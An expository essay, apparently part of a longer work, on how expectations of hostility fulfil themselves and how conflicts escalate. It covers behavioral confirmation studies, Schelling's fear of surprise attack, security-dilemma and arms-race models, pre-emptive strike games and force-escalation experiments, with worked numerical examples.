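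How often people produce the hostility they expect depends on how many of their expectations are false to begin with. In an invented example, 100 people each expect a stranger to be hostile, and 30 of them are wrong. If 60% of those 30 act with hostility, and half of their targets respond in kind, 9 expectations come true because of the perceivers' own acts. If 80 people had been wrong, the figure would be 24. An experiment can estimate how perceivers act on a false belief and how targets respond, but estimating the share of beliefs that are false requires observing people whose beliefs were not supplied by an experimenter.

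The other two rates may not carry over either. Experimenters write descriptions that people will find convincing, and they keep the perceiver from asking anyone who knows the target. In ordinary life, someone who hears that a new colleague is vicious can ask around or wait a week to see. Raudenbush's two-week finding suggests that even brief experience with a person protects against false reports about them. The noise contest is therefore good evidence that a false belief can bring out hostility, but not of how often it does.

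### Targets who push back

William Swann, who had run the noise contest with Mark Snyder, later studied how targets defeat false expectations. He argued that people generally want others to see them as they see themselves, and that they work to correct mistaken impressions. In *A Battle of Wills* (1984), Swann and Robin Ely tested this motive against behavioral confirmation. They led perceivers to believe something about a target's extraversion that contradicted the target's view of herself, then had the perceivers interview the targets. Perceivers varied in how certain they were of their expectations, and targets varied in how certain they were of their self-views.

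The targets behaved as expected in only one of the four combinations, when the perceiver was confident and the target was unsure of herself. Targets who were sure of themselves behaved according to their own self-image even when the perceiver was confident, and they tended to persuade the perceiver of it. The target's self-image also prevailed when both were unsure.

Most people don't think of themselves as hostile, but they can still retaliate when treated as enemies. This makes hostility different from extraversion. If an interviewer mistakes a lively woman for a shy one and asks her dull questions, she can still give lively answers. But if a man mistakes a peaceful neighbor for an enemy and throws rocks at him, the neighbor can be certain that he is peaceful and still throw them back. The targets in the noise contest seem to have retaliated in this way. A firm self-image probably does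 more to keep a person from accepting a hostile label, and carrying it into later encounters, than to keep him from retaliating on the spot.

People can also resist an expectation better when they know about it. In 1985, James Hilton and John Darley had perceivers talk to people whom they expected to be cold. Targets who knew about this expectation dispelled it, but perceivers still thought the other targets were cold. In *Targets' Awareness of Expectations and Behavioral Confirmation in Ongoing Interactions* (2002), Arthur Stukas and Snyder studied the same question in interactions that continue. Awareness should matter more there, because a target who keeps getting the same odd treatment has time to work out the reason and try a different response.

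Klein and Snyder (2003), in *Stereotypes and behavioral confirmation*, also treat awareness as central. They propose that when people think they can leave their group for another, the "crucial factor" is whether a target realizes that the perceiver may be stereotyping him. Targets who don't realize it are especially likely to confirm the stereotype, while those who do may try to distance themselves from the group. The proposal covers stereotypes in general. A man whom strangers take for a thug because of his neighborhood may be able to show them that he is different, but only if he understands why they are crossing the street to avoid him.

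### What perceivers want

A perceiver's aims can also keep a false expectation from fulfilling itself. In 1989, Steven Neuberg had people interview job applicants by telephone after some interviewers had received a false, unflattering report about one applicant. Applicants with a bad report did worse in the interview, as the first view would predict. But when Neuberg asked interviewers to form as accurate an impression as they could, they had a reason to check the report. They listened more and asked fairer questions, and the report no longer hurt the applicant's performance.

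Power seems to matter for a similar reason. *Prophecies of Power* (Copeland, 1994) reports an experiment in which either the perceiver or the target could decide whether the other got to play a game for money. Targets came to behave as expected only when the perceiver had this power. People with power said they mainly wanted to find out about their partner, while those without it said they wanted the conversation to go well. A target who wants to please will follow the perceiver's lead, so if the perceiver's questions assume she is outgoing, she will probably act outgoing.

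With hostility, this effect of power could be reversed. An employee who needs her suspicious boss's approval has strong reason to be agreeable, which would prove the boss wrong. But the boss can be rude to her with little risk, whereas two equals both have to worry about retaliation. So unequal power may produce more hostile treatment but less open retaliation, and the weaker party may become withdrawn or resentful, which the stronger party then takes for hostility. Copeland's experiment dealt with sociability, so it can't show which effect is larger.

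### Answering expected coldness with warmth

Instead of acting on a low opinion or checking it, a perceiver may do the opposite of what it suggests. Ickes, Patterson and Rajecki (1982) led one member of each pair to expect either a friendly or an unfriendly partner, then observed the two together, face to face and without a set task. Perceivers who expected a friendly partner used a "reciprocity strategy", treating the partner as they expected to be treated, and the two liked each other. Those who expected an unfriendly partner compensated by smiling unusually often, but they also distrusted their partners and did not like them much.

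In a second experiment, perceivers met someone who was secretly working for the researchers. They expected this person to be either similar to them or different, and those who expected someone different also compensated. In both experiments, perceivers kept their original expectations, whichever strategy they used.

These results show that people who expect bad behavior don't always behave badly themselves. Some men in the noise contest held back despite expecting a hostile opponent, and in Ickes and colleagues' first experiment, extra warmth was the usual response. Expecting hostility can lead to aggression, submission or extra warmth, so knowing what someone expects isn't enough to predict what he will do.

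The most likely reason for the difference is that the perceivers had different options and different things to fear. An unfriendly conversation partner can be dull or rude, but smiling at him carries no risk. In the noise contest, a player who held back risked a blast of noise and a defeat. People probably compensate when they expect unpleasantness and can be nice safely, and defend themselves when they expect harm. If so, the conversation experiment is better evidence of how people treat neighbors they expect to be cold than neighbors they expect to be dangerous.

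The low opinions persisted, which is less reassuring. A perceiver who smiled throughout a conversation may think it was pleasant only because of his own effort. He may be partly right, since even an unfriendly person might well return a very warm greeting. Compensation can therefore prevent conflict for a while without removing the suspicion, which can resurface the first time the other person is tired or short-tempered.

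### When small effects matter

People who think expectations can produce the behavior they predict can accept that the average effect is small, as Jussim reports, and still think it important, because small effects could add up over many encounters. *Construing and constructing others* argues that one person's expectations are likely to lead another to confirm them in natural settings, and that this may help perpetuate stereotypes and the structure of society.

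Whether the effect of expectations becomes large over repeated encounters depends on how much of it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that each encounter closes a tenth of the gap between the target's behavior and what the perceiver expects. If nothing wears off, ten encounters close about 65% of the gap. If half of the accumulated change wears off before each new encounter, the total never exceeds about 18%. Jussim and Harber concluded that classroom effects tend to fade, so the second case looks more realistic, at least for schools.

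Both calculations assume that the perceiver never changes his mind. That is unlikely in a classroom, where a new teacher sees new evidence each year. It is more plausible between two neighbors who have fallen out, because each deals with the same person for years and avoids the friendly contact that might change his opinion. The effects could also add up if many people share one mistaken belief, because their errors don't cancel out and the target gets the same treatment wherever he goes.

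A low average effect of expectations can hide large effects on the people whom others most often misjudge. Jussim and Harber allow that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among students from stigmatized groups, and Jussim's 2012 chapter reports unusually large effects among students who faced some stigma because of their race, class or low achievement. He holds this conclusion tentatively because few studies have looked at such conditions. It is also unclear whether the effects do more harm than good. His own research found some of the largest effects when teachers expected more of students than their records justified, but several other studies found more harm than help.

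Jussim's view fits better when people know each other's record and can easily correct their mistakes. Colleagues who have worked together for a year will rarely turn hostile because one of them believed a rumor. The case for behavioral confirmation is stronger when strangers meet without any reputation, the perceiver is confident, and neither can easily protect himself or reassure the other without seeming to attack. The noise contest combined nearly all of these conditions. Some real encounters do too, such as an armed patrol stopping a car at night, and for them the classroom average of 0.07 is probably too low. Nobody has measured the rate in such encounters the way researchers have in schools, so any specific figure would be a guess.

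Awareness is the hardest of these conditions to count for either side of the debate. A target who learns that someone expects him to be cold can try to be charming. But if he learns that the person expects him to attack, he also knows that they may be preparing to strike first, and charm may not seem like enough.

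## The case that mutual fear is a reasonable response to uncertainty

Someone who suspects he is about to be attacked may decide to attack first without being cruel or mistaken. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in an essay first published in 1958 as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagines a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot him, or that the man expects the burglar to shoot. Either thought is a reason to fire first, and the man can reason the same way about the burglar.

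Neither man here has believed anything false, whereas the trouble in Snyder and Swann's noise contest began with a forged questionnaire. Each man is unsure what the other will do, and waiting to find out could get him killed. Schelling points out that business partners are in the same position if each could run off with the firm's money, and so are gangsters who might inform on one another. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and researchers have more recently had language models play it as a game.

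### When attacking is the safer choice

A variant of the stag hunt shows how two parties who both prefer peace can end up fighting. As before, each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both and is worth 4 to A, while being attacked while holding back is the worst and is worth 0. A's best choice therefore depends on the chance, p, that B will attack. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average. Attacking is worth 3 if B holds back and 2 if B attacks, which averages 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. The two choices are equally good when p is one third. If A puts the chance at 20%, holding back is worth 3.2 and attacking 2.8. At 40%, holding back is worth 2.4 and attacking 2.6, so A should attack even though B will probably hold back.

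Suppose that attacking someone who holds back is worth 5 instead of 3. Attacking is then worth 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p whatever p is. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A would attack even if it were certain that B would hold back, so fear isn't needed to explain the attack, and reassurance would not prevent it. Much of the disagreement about a real conflict is about whether that payoff is closer to 3 or to 5.

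Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, review models in which each side is either "normal", with preferences like those in the table, or "bad", and always attacks. Peace is possible only if the probability each side assigns to the other being bad is below a limit. That limit falls if a surprise attack becomes more rewarding or being attacked becomes more harmful. Even below the limit, two normal sides will both attack if each expects the other to.

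Trust also has to be mutual, because a player with a good reputation can still be attacked if it distrusts the other. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is bad. With the payoffs in the table, A will attack. If B is normal, it can work this out and will attack too. B knows that A would prefer peace, but it attacks because it also knows that A is afraid.

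Letting one side move first can help keep the peace if the other side sees that move accurately. If A attacks first, B fights back and both get 2. If A holds back, a normal B sees this and holds back too, and A gets 4. Holding back is therefore worthwhile for A as long as the chance that B is bad is no more than 50%, compared with 33% when both sides move at once. But if B has a one in four chance of mistaking A's restraint for an attack, and would respond by attacking, the limit drops back to 33%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that taking turns undermines peace only when the fear of being misread is large enough.

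### How a small fear can spread

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who developed the theory of the security dilemma in the 1970s, thought that confusion was part of the cause. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes him as writing that the theory, if correct, is correct "partly because the actors do not understand it or follow its prescriptions". That sounds sensible, because two people who had studied the table should agree to take 4 each.

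Schelling asked whether fear of the other side's fear could lead even two rational people to attack. His first model gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, mutual attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. If both players had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both chose to hold back. If one had an 80% chance, both chose to attack. Either the basic risk gave at least one player a good reason to attack, or neither player had one. The thought "he thinks I think he'll attack" added nothing, and the danger never built up gradually.

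Fear can build up gradually if people differ in how much risk they will accept. In the table, A attacks once the chance of being attacked passes one third. Someone who valued attacking a peaceful party at 3.5 would attack once that chance passed 20%, while someone whose guilt lowered the value to 1 would attack only once it passed 60%.

Suppose 10% of a population always attack, and everyone else attacks once the share of attackers they expect passes their own threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 60% in one population and from 30% to 90% in another.

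| Share expected to attack | Thresholds 0 to 60% | Thresholds 30% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one step of reasoning | 25% | 10% |
| After two | 47.5% | 10% |
| After three | 81.25% | 10% |
| After four | 100% | 10% |

Suppose two populations of equal size each contain 10% who always attack, while everyone else attacks only if the share of attackers they expect reaches their personal threshold. In the more fearful population, a sixth of those who don't always attack have thresholds below 10%. They make up 15% of everyone, so the expected share of attackers rises to 25%. That is enough to make people with thresholds up to 25% attack too, which raises the expected share again. In the calmer population, nobody has a threshold low enough for the original 10% to make them attack.

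All of these steps can happen in people's heads before anyone acts. The table therefore shows how expectations can grow, not how blows get harder from one exchange to the next.

In the calmer population, a false rumor could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it persuades everyone that 80% will attack, 85% have reason to attack. Once people expect 85%, that share rises to 92.5%, and then to everyone. If they instead believe 60% will attack, the expected share falls step by step back to 10%. The dividing line is 70%. The fearful population would reach 100% from any starting point, and its members would be right to expect everyone to attack.

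Baliga and Sjöström proved a more general result of this kind. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but only the range of possible costs for the other. If only one builds, it makes a small gain and the other suffers a loss, d, which is greater than any possible cost of building. The few governments whose costs are below that small gain will build whatever the other does.

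The outcome depends on what the article calls the multiplier condition, which requires F(c) × d to be at least as large as c for every possible cost c. Here F(c) is the chance that the other government's cost of building is c or less, and d is the loss from being unarmed when the other government builds. Suppose d is 10, costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, and the gain from building alone is 0.1. Only 1.25% of governments would build regardless of what the other does. But a government with a cost of 4 knows that half of all possible rivals have lower costs. If all of those rivals build, staying unarmed means an expected loss of 5, so building at a cost of 4 is better. The same reasoning applies at every other cost, so an arms race is certain even though it is very unlikely that either government wanted one.

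The process stops if governments with low costs are rare enough, and it can't start if everyone knows one side's preferences. So Jervis's appeal to confusion isn't necessary, though it may still describe many real arms races.

However, the proof requires each government to follow a long chain of reasoning and count on the other to do the same. Schelling had already remarked that a person can follow such a chain only as far as his time and "intellectual stamina" allow. People who stop after one or two steps would put the risk in the fearful population at 25% or 47.5%, and many of them would hold back.

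Schelling also described how rational parties can frighten each other without a long chain of reasoning. A country's warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. If an attack starts to seem more likely, the country will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds. That makes it more likely to launch its own planes because of a seagull. The other country is now in more danger, so it lowers its own standard of evidence. If both are equally likely to attack on purpose, they would be better off without warning systems. But neither can check how the other has told its officers to interpret the radar, so neither can rely on a promise to be patient.

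### Paying to strike first

Laboratory games can test whether people attack when they have nothing to gain from it except safety. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game in which each of two players could attack the other. According to *What Lies Beneath*, a summary on the psychology website Hey Sigmund, both players received 1,500 points if neither pressed a red button. If one pressed it, the attacker lost 100 points, and the opponent lost 1,000 and could no longer press the button. Most players who thought their opponent could attack them pressed it.

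Greed can't explain the attacks, because an attacker ended up with at most 1,400 points. Prejudice doesn't seem to explain them either. The researchers divided players into two groups on trivial grounds, and players attacked members of their own group about as readily as members of the other.

Spite is harder to rule out, since a player might give up 100 points just to make someone else lose 1,000. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested this with 176 participants in the same game and found that people attacked out of fear, not spite. These experiments separate fear from both greed and spite more cleanly than a prisoner's dilemma can.

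Simunovic argues in her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, that remaining passive is clearly the better choice, and that people attack even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack. Passivity is certainly better for the pair, but whether it is better for one player depends on the opponent. If pressing the button to attack always prevents an attack by the opponent, pressing is the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds 10%, because a player gives up 100 points to avoid losing 1,000. If the opponent presses first half the time when both want to press, the threshold is about 18%. Since most players attacked, anyone who put the risk above that was right. The expectation that makes attacking sensible may be quite accurate, which fits Jussim's view of expectations, even though everyone loses by acting on it.

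Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game in which two players built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could disable the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could never strike back. The stakes rose as the players' savings grew. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite from the fear of spite, and found no pure nastiness. This design is closer to a long relationship than a single press of a button is, and its threat is much more severe.

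It is less clear that players in these games *feel* afraid. *Preemptive Strikes* (Halevy, 2017) reports five studies in which fear, anger, disgust and happiness had either no relationship with attacks or an inconsistent one. But people who recalled a hopeful experience attacked less often than people who recalled a frightening or happy one, and less often than a control group. In another of the studies, people attacked less after thinking about what makes others trustworthy. The studies concern situations in which, as Stanford Graduate School of Business reports, both parties would rather not attack. They compare emotions and don't measure how much greed contributes.

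This is a problem for the word "fear" more than for Schelling's argument, which requires only that a person think an attack is likely enough. A calm player and a terrified one who both put the risk at 30% have the same reason to strike. Hope and trust might work by lowering that estimate, although hope could also make people more willing to accept the same risk. Halevy later gave fear a larger role. In *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression, and dominance complementarity* (2023), he lists pre-emptive strikes among the things that fear may prompt.

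People may also respond differently in groups. In a group version of the game, Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found that a potential threat produced intense fear and hope but did not change how often people struck first, perhaps because the two emotions cancel out. What two strangers do with a button may therefore not carry over to gangs or armies, where people must also think about what their own side will do.

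### What a game's name can change

The button experiments changed the danger players faced. Researchers can also test whether expectations matter by keeping the payoffs the same and changing something that might affect only what players expect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross did this in 2004 by changing the name of a prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more when the experimenters called it the Community Game than when they called it the Wall Street Game.

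There are at least two explanations. The word "community" might change people's preferences by making them want to be kind, or it might change their beliefs by making them expect the other player to cooperate. Only the second explanation would support the view that people behave badly because of what they expect.

In *Social framing effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tested which it was. They also found more cooperation when the game was called the Community Game than when it was called the Stock Market Game. They then ran a version in which only one of the two players controlled her own action. She no longer had to guess what another person would choose, but a name that made her want to be kind should still have had that effect. The difference between the names disappeared, both in this version and when the players moved one after the other. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded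 that the name does not work by triggering a desire to cooperate.

Beliefs about the other player matter in a prisoner's dilemma because many people would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat her, even if cheating would earn them more. When we include this preference, their real payoffs are those of a stag hunt, and they defect mainly because they don't want to be the only one who cooperates. This also explains why expectations and cooperation rose together in the prisoner's dilemmas that Charness and colleagues ran.

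Later studies support the role of beliefs but not the idea that friendly names produce friendly behavior. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people played a repeated game in which one player moved first, and they contributed *more* when it was called the Wall Street game. The difference vanished once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold and colleagues (2023) used games where people contribute to a common fund, and measured players' beliefs separately from their preferences, or how much they cared about the other players. The effects of the names were mixed, but beliefs and preferences each helped predict how much people cooperated.

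### When the other side really is hostile

Toughness can also make strategic sense. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare compares two models that Jervis described in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In both, governments cause wars by adopting policies that they wrongly expect will make the other side give in. In the spiral model, a government threatens a rival that is mostly frightened, which frightens it further. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to a rival that wants more, and the rival takes them as a sign of weakness. The concessions that would help in the spiral model are therefore a mistake in the deterrence model, and the reverse is true of threats.

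Misperception is central to both of these models, but not to Schelling's argument. Another handout from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore uses "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and calls those that come from competition for security "tragic" spirals.

Fear can even keep the peace if fighting is costly enough. Suppose that mutual attack is worth 0 to each side, giving way to an attacker is worth 2, mutual restraint is worth 4, and attacking someone who gives way is worth 5. This game is called chicken, and attacking is the better choice only if the chance of being attacked is *below* one third. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes both chicken and the stag hunt. In each game, some people always attack, some never do, and moderates decide based on what they expect the other side to do. Expecting an attack makes moderates more inclined to attack in a stag hunt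 but less inclined to in chicken. Reassuring a moderate opponent in chicken may therefore invite an attack.

Against a party that always attacks, restraint brings 0 in the original table, while attacking brings 2. Defenses can limit the damage, and they can also make attacking less attractive than peace. Suppose an aggressor would get 5 from attacking an unprotected neighbor and 4 from peace. If the neighbor builds a wall that reduces the 5 to 3, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and the aggressor prefers peace as long as he doesn't think an attack on himself too likely.

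The wall works this way only if it doesn't also make the neighbor better at attacking. Schelling gives the example of two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the partnership's vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because neither can do business until both feel safe. For the same reason, he argues, a country might benefit from giving its enemy better warning of an attack. But Baliga and Sjöström note that in practice there is little distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, so the arms a country buys for protection will usually alarm its neighbors.

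The same policy can suit one opponent and fail with another. In 1912, Britain tried to head off a battleship-building race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany refused, and the race went on. In 1935, Britain tried much the same approach with Hitler, signing a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. British leaders knew they could not easily judge his true strength but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler signed agreements he did not intend to keep and used the time to arm.

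People who favor deterrence often argue that a concession to one opponent encourages others. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, accepts that this can happen but shows it isn't a general rule. A state with limited resources and several challengers may have to concede to one of them to deter the rest. So even someone who is sure an opponent is hostile sometimes has a reason to concede.

Researchers disagree about how often conflicts are tragic, meaning that both sides only want security. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who concluded from a model of a single encounter that wars between such states are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts". They reply that this need not hold when the parties meet repeatedly. Both claims come from models, not counts of actual wars, and neither establishes whether a given rival is frightened or greedy.

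### Telling a frightened party from a hostile one

Much of what people treat as evidence of hostility is also consistent with fear. A frightened party and a hostile one will both buy weapons, fight back when attacked, and say similar things. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe how the United States and China blamed each other at a conference in 2022. The American defense secretary said that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's had. The Chinese defense minister said that the mainland was not the one changing the status quo.

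In Baliga and Sjöström's model, letting governments exchange messages before they decide whether to build weapons can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided very few would build regardless. The most and least aggressive governments send a conciliatory message, and those in between send a tough one. The peaceful governments mean it, while the most aggressive want to catch a peaceful opponent unarmed. A conciliatory message therefore lowers the risk without proving that the sender is harmless. Messages would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would build whatever they heard.

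The best way to tell fear from hostility is to watch what the other party does when it has less to fear. If one side visibly gives up some of its ability to attack, while keeping enough to protect itself, a frightened opponent should relax and a hostile one should press its advantage. A show of strength should instead make the frightened one arm and the hostile one back down. In the button game, one could remove the reason for fear by disconnecting one player's button. The other player would then be safe, so if he still gave up 100 points to attack, fear would not explain it. Outside the laboratory, one can look at how a party treats those who are too weak to threaten it.

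Such a test can be worthwhile even when suspicion is high. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a game by Kydd in which the parties play twice, so a party can learn from the first round. Suppose the payoffs are those in the original table, and A holds back in the first round and then copies what B did. Against a normal B who does the same, A gets 4 twice, for a total of 8. Against a B who always attacks, A gets 0 and then 2, for a total of 2. If A instead attacks from the start, it gets 3 and then 2 against a normal B, who now takes A for an aggressor, for a total of 5. Against a B who always attacks, it gets 2 twice, for a total of 4. Holding back is better as long as the chance that B always attacks is less than 60%, compared with 33% in a single round.

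The calculation assumes that a hostile B attacks at the first opportunity. A hostile B that can wait would hold back in the first round and attack in the second, when A has stopped worrying. A therefore learns more from showing restraint when doing so offers B something that a hostile party would want to take at once, but the more A offers, the more it loses if B takes it.

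## Whether a hostile exchange grows or dies down

If B does take it, A has to decide how hard to hit back, and B then has to respond. The hostility can then fade, continue at about the same level, or grow, and only growth counts as escalation.

Suppose we can measure the severity of each act as a number. A answers every act with m times the severity he received, and B answers with n times. Each round of replies multiplies the severity by m × n, so the exchange grows if m × n is more than 1, stays at the same level if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is less. In the table, A always returns 1.5 times the severity he receives.

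| | A's first act | B's reply | A's reply | B's reply | A's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B returns 0.8 times | 10 | 8 | 12 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| B returns 0.6 times | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

In the first row, B always hits back more softly than A hit him, and the fight still grows. In the second, A overreacts every time, and the fight still dies down. So one can't tell whether a fight will grow or die down by watching only one of the people in it. B can stop the growth without help from A by returning less than two thirds of what he gets.

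### The echo of a single mistake

If each side copies the other, m × n is 1. Game theorists call this policy tit for tat. A player cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. Suppose two such players meet in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and A defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
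| B's move | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

From round 3 on, A and B take turns betraying each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Someone who started watching in round 4 would see B betray a cooperative A, and someone who started in round 5 would see A betray a cooperative B.

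The betrayals never get worse, because defecting is the only hostile move in the game. A second accident can restore cooperation if the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake. It is just as likely that the other player defects by mistake, in which case both defect from then on and get 1 point each per round. If rare accidents keep happening, the players spend half their time taking turns defecting, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting, for an average of 2.25 points per round. Strategies that sometimes forgive a defection can end the echo, but strict copying needs another accident to end it.

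### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out a similar condition for arms races in the 1930s. He let x and y stand for the armaments of two countries and wrote down how fast each one changes:

change in x = k × y − a × x + g

change in y = l × x − b × y + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h represent grievances and ambitions unrelated to the other side's arms. The race settles at a steady level if a × b is greater than k × l. If a × b is smaller and both countries have some grievance, their arms grow without limit.

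This is the earlier condition in a different form. If y stayed fixed and there were no grievances, the first country would stop arming once x reached k/a times y. So k/a corresponds to m, and l/b corresponds to n. The race settles if the product of k/a and l/b is less than 1.

The equations also show how a false suspicion can come true without starting a runaway arms race. Suppose that a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 2. Both countries' arms levels then settle at 4. If the first country becomes more suspicious for no good reason and g rises to 3, its level settles at about 5.3. Its neighbor's level rises from 4 and settles at about 4.7, even though the neighbor's own grievances haven't changed. Through behavioral confirmation, the suspicion has produced the bigger army that the first country can point to as proof that it was right.

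A fixed amount of distrust only raises the level at which the two sides settle. For arms to keep growing, suspicion would have to make the country react more strongly to its neighbor. With the other numbers unchanged, k would have to rise above 2. Hostile attribution might have this effect, since a government that sees every new truck as preparation for invasion will react to more of what its neighbor does.

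Richardson meant his equations to describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments that can see where an arms race is heading may behave differently.

### Pressing harder without meaning to

In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) measured this kind of growth in the force people used on each other. Two people rested their left index fingers in molded supports and took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. A motor began the exchange by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The researchers told each participant to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions.

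The force rose in all six pairs, by an average of 38% at each turn. If both people return 1.38 times what they get, m × n is about 1.9, so the force nearly doubles each time both have replied. A push of 0.25 newtons becomes 0.9 after four turns and 3.3 after eight, about thirteen times the original force.

An exchange can escalate without anyone holding a hostile belief. The participants had no quarrel, and their task was to keep the force equal. Shergill and colleagues think the force grew because a push feels weaker to the person who makes it. On their account, the brain predicts what a person's own movements will feel like and weakens those sensations, which makes unexpected ones from outside stand out. Someone who feels only 72% of his own push has to press 38% harder than he was pushed before the two pushes seem equal.

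To test this, the researchers had 12 more people each match a force on their own. A motor pressed on the person's left finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with their right hand. They consistently pressed too hard, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, a later paper that models the same task, also reports that healthy people consistently press too hard when they press directly, but not when they use a joystick or slider.

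If Shergill and colleagues are right, two children who have been hitting each other may both be honest when they say the other hit harder. Each could then come to expect hostility because the fight grew, although the expectation is usually thought to come first.

In the matching test, people press one of their own fingers with another and feel the force in both, whereas in the exchange they press on someone else's finger and can judge the force only through the finger they press with. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, raised this difference as an objection and had eight people feel a force and reproduce it with the same finger. They pressed too hard after forces below about 2 newtons and too softly after larger ones.

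Takagi and colleagues then had 16 pairs pass a force back and forth six times with a curtain between them, starting at between 2 and 10 newtons. The large forces shrank, and the exchanges settled at around 2 to 3 newtons. Shergill's pairs had climbed to about that level, but they had never started with a large force.

A hostile exchange can escalate at first and then level off. Suppose that each person replies with 1 newton plus 60% of the force he felt. An exchange that starts at 0.25 newtons rises to about 1.2, then 1.7, then 2.0. One that starts at 10 falls to 7, then 5.2, then about 4.1. Both approach 2.5 newtons. Someone who saw only the first exchange would report rapid escalation, but would be wrong to think it could go on forever. The fixed 1 newton plays the same role as a grievance in Richardson's equations.

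Takagi and colleagues also tested 15 pairs who sat face to face without the curtain. Of these 30 people, 22 pressed much more softly than their partners had, and the force between them quickly died away. In each pair, either both people did this or neither did, which suggests that one person's restraint encouraged the other's. The researchers don't know why these people held back. They may have been uneasy under a stranger's gaze, or may have eased off after seeing their partner react. A quirk of the nervous system should have affected pairs with and without the curtain equally, so it can't fully explain how two people trade force.

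### Why people repay taking more harshly than giving

An instrument can measure how hard a push is, but people have to judge how bad most hostile acts are. Keysar and colleagues (2008), in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, studied this in five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. They compared acts of giving and taking that led to the same final division of the money.

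Medical Xpress' *The more you take the more you lose* (2008), a news release from the University of Chicago, describes one comparison of giving and taking with 40 students. In the giving version, a player who had $100 gave $50 to the other. When the roles were reversed, the players who had received $50 gave back $49.50 on average. In the taking version, the first player had $100 and the other took $50. When the first players had their turn to take, they left their partners with only $42 on average. The students did not keep the money, but the results were the same on the streets of downtown Chicago, where people played for $10 and kept what they got.

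Both groups had just been through a fifty-fifty split, so the amounts can't explain the difference. Keysar and colleagues found that people see giving as more generous than taking, even if the outcome is identical. They also ruled out the explanation that the difference comes only from losing money rather than gaining it. Keysar thinks that the person who slights someone doesn't appreciate how strongly the other feels it, and that the slighted person can't imagine this, so he takes the slight as deliberate and responds more strongly. In the finger experiment, too, an act seemed different to the person doing it than to the person receiving it.

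A single reply is only weak evidence of escalation. A player who leaves a partner with $42 out of $100 has taken $58 in return for $50, or 1.16 times as much. If both players kept taking 1.16 times what the other had just taken, the amounts would go from $50 to $58, $67, $78 and $90, and the next reply would take the whole $100. Keysar and colleagues also studied repeated exchanges, and found that players who took from each other became greedier as they went on. These players did escalate, though only over how to divide money that someone was going to get anyway.

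*An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* reports a similar imbalance. People are more likely to lower someone's earnings in response to bad intentions than to raise them in response to good ones, as the economist Offerman had found in 2002. This result is about how likely people are to respond, and doesn't show that their responses get harsher. In *How Conflicts Escalate*, Krakovsky quotes Keysar's advice that someone who wants to undo a bad act has to do more than return an equal favor.

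### Aggressive people and their opponents

In *Creating Your Own Hostile Environment*, Anderson, Buckley and Carnagey (2008) asked whether aggressive people make others aggressive toward them. Pairs of college students competed in a reaction-time contest and repeatedly set each other's punishments. Both players were real, and they were strangers in separate rooms.

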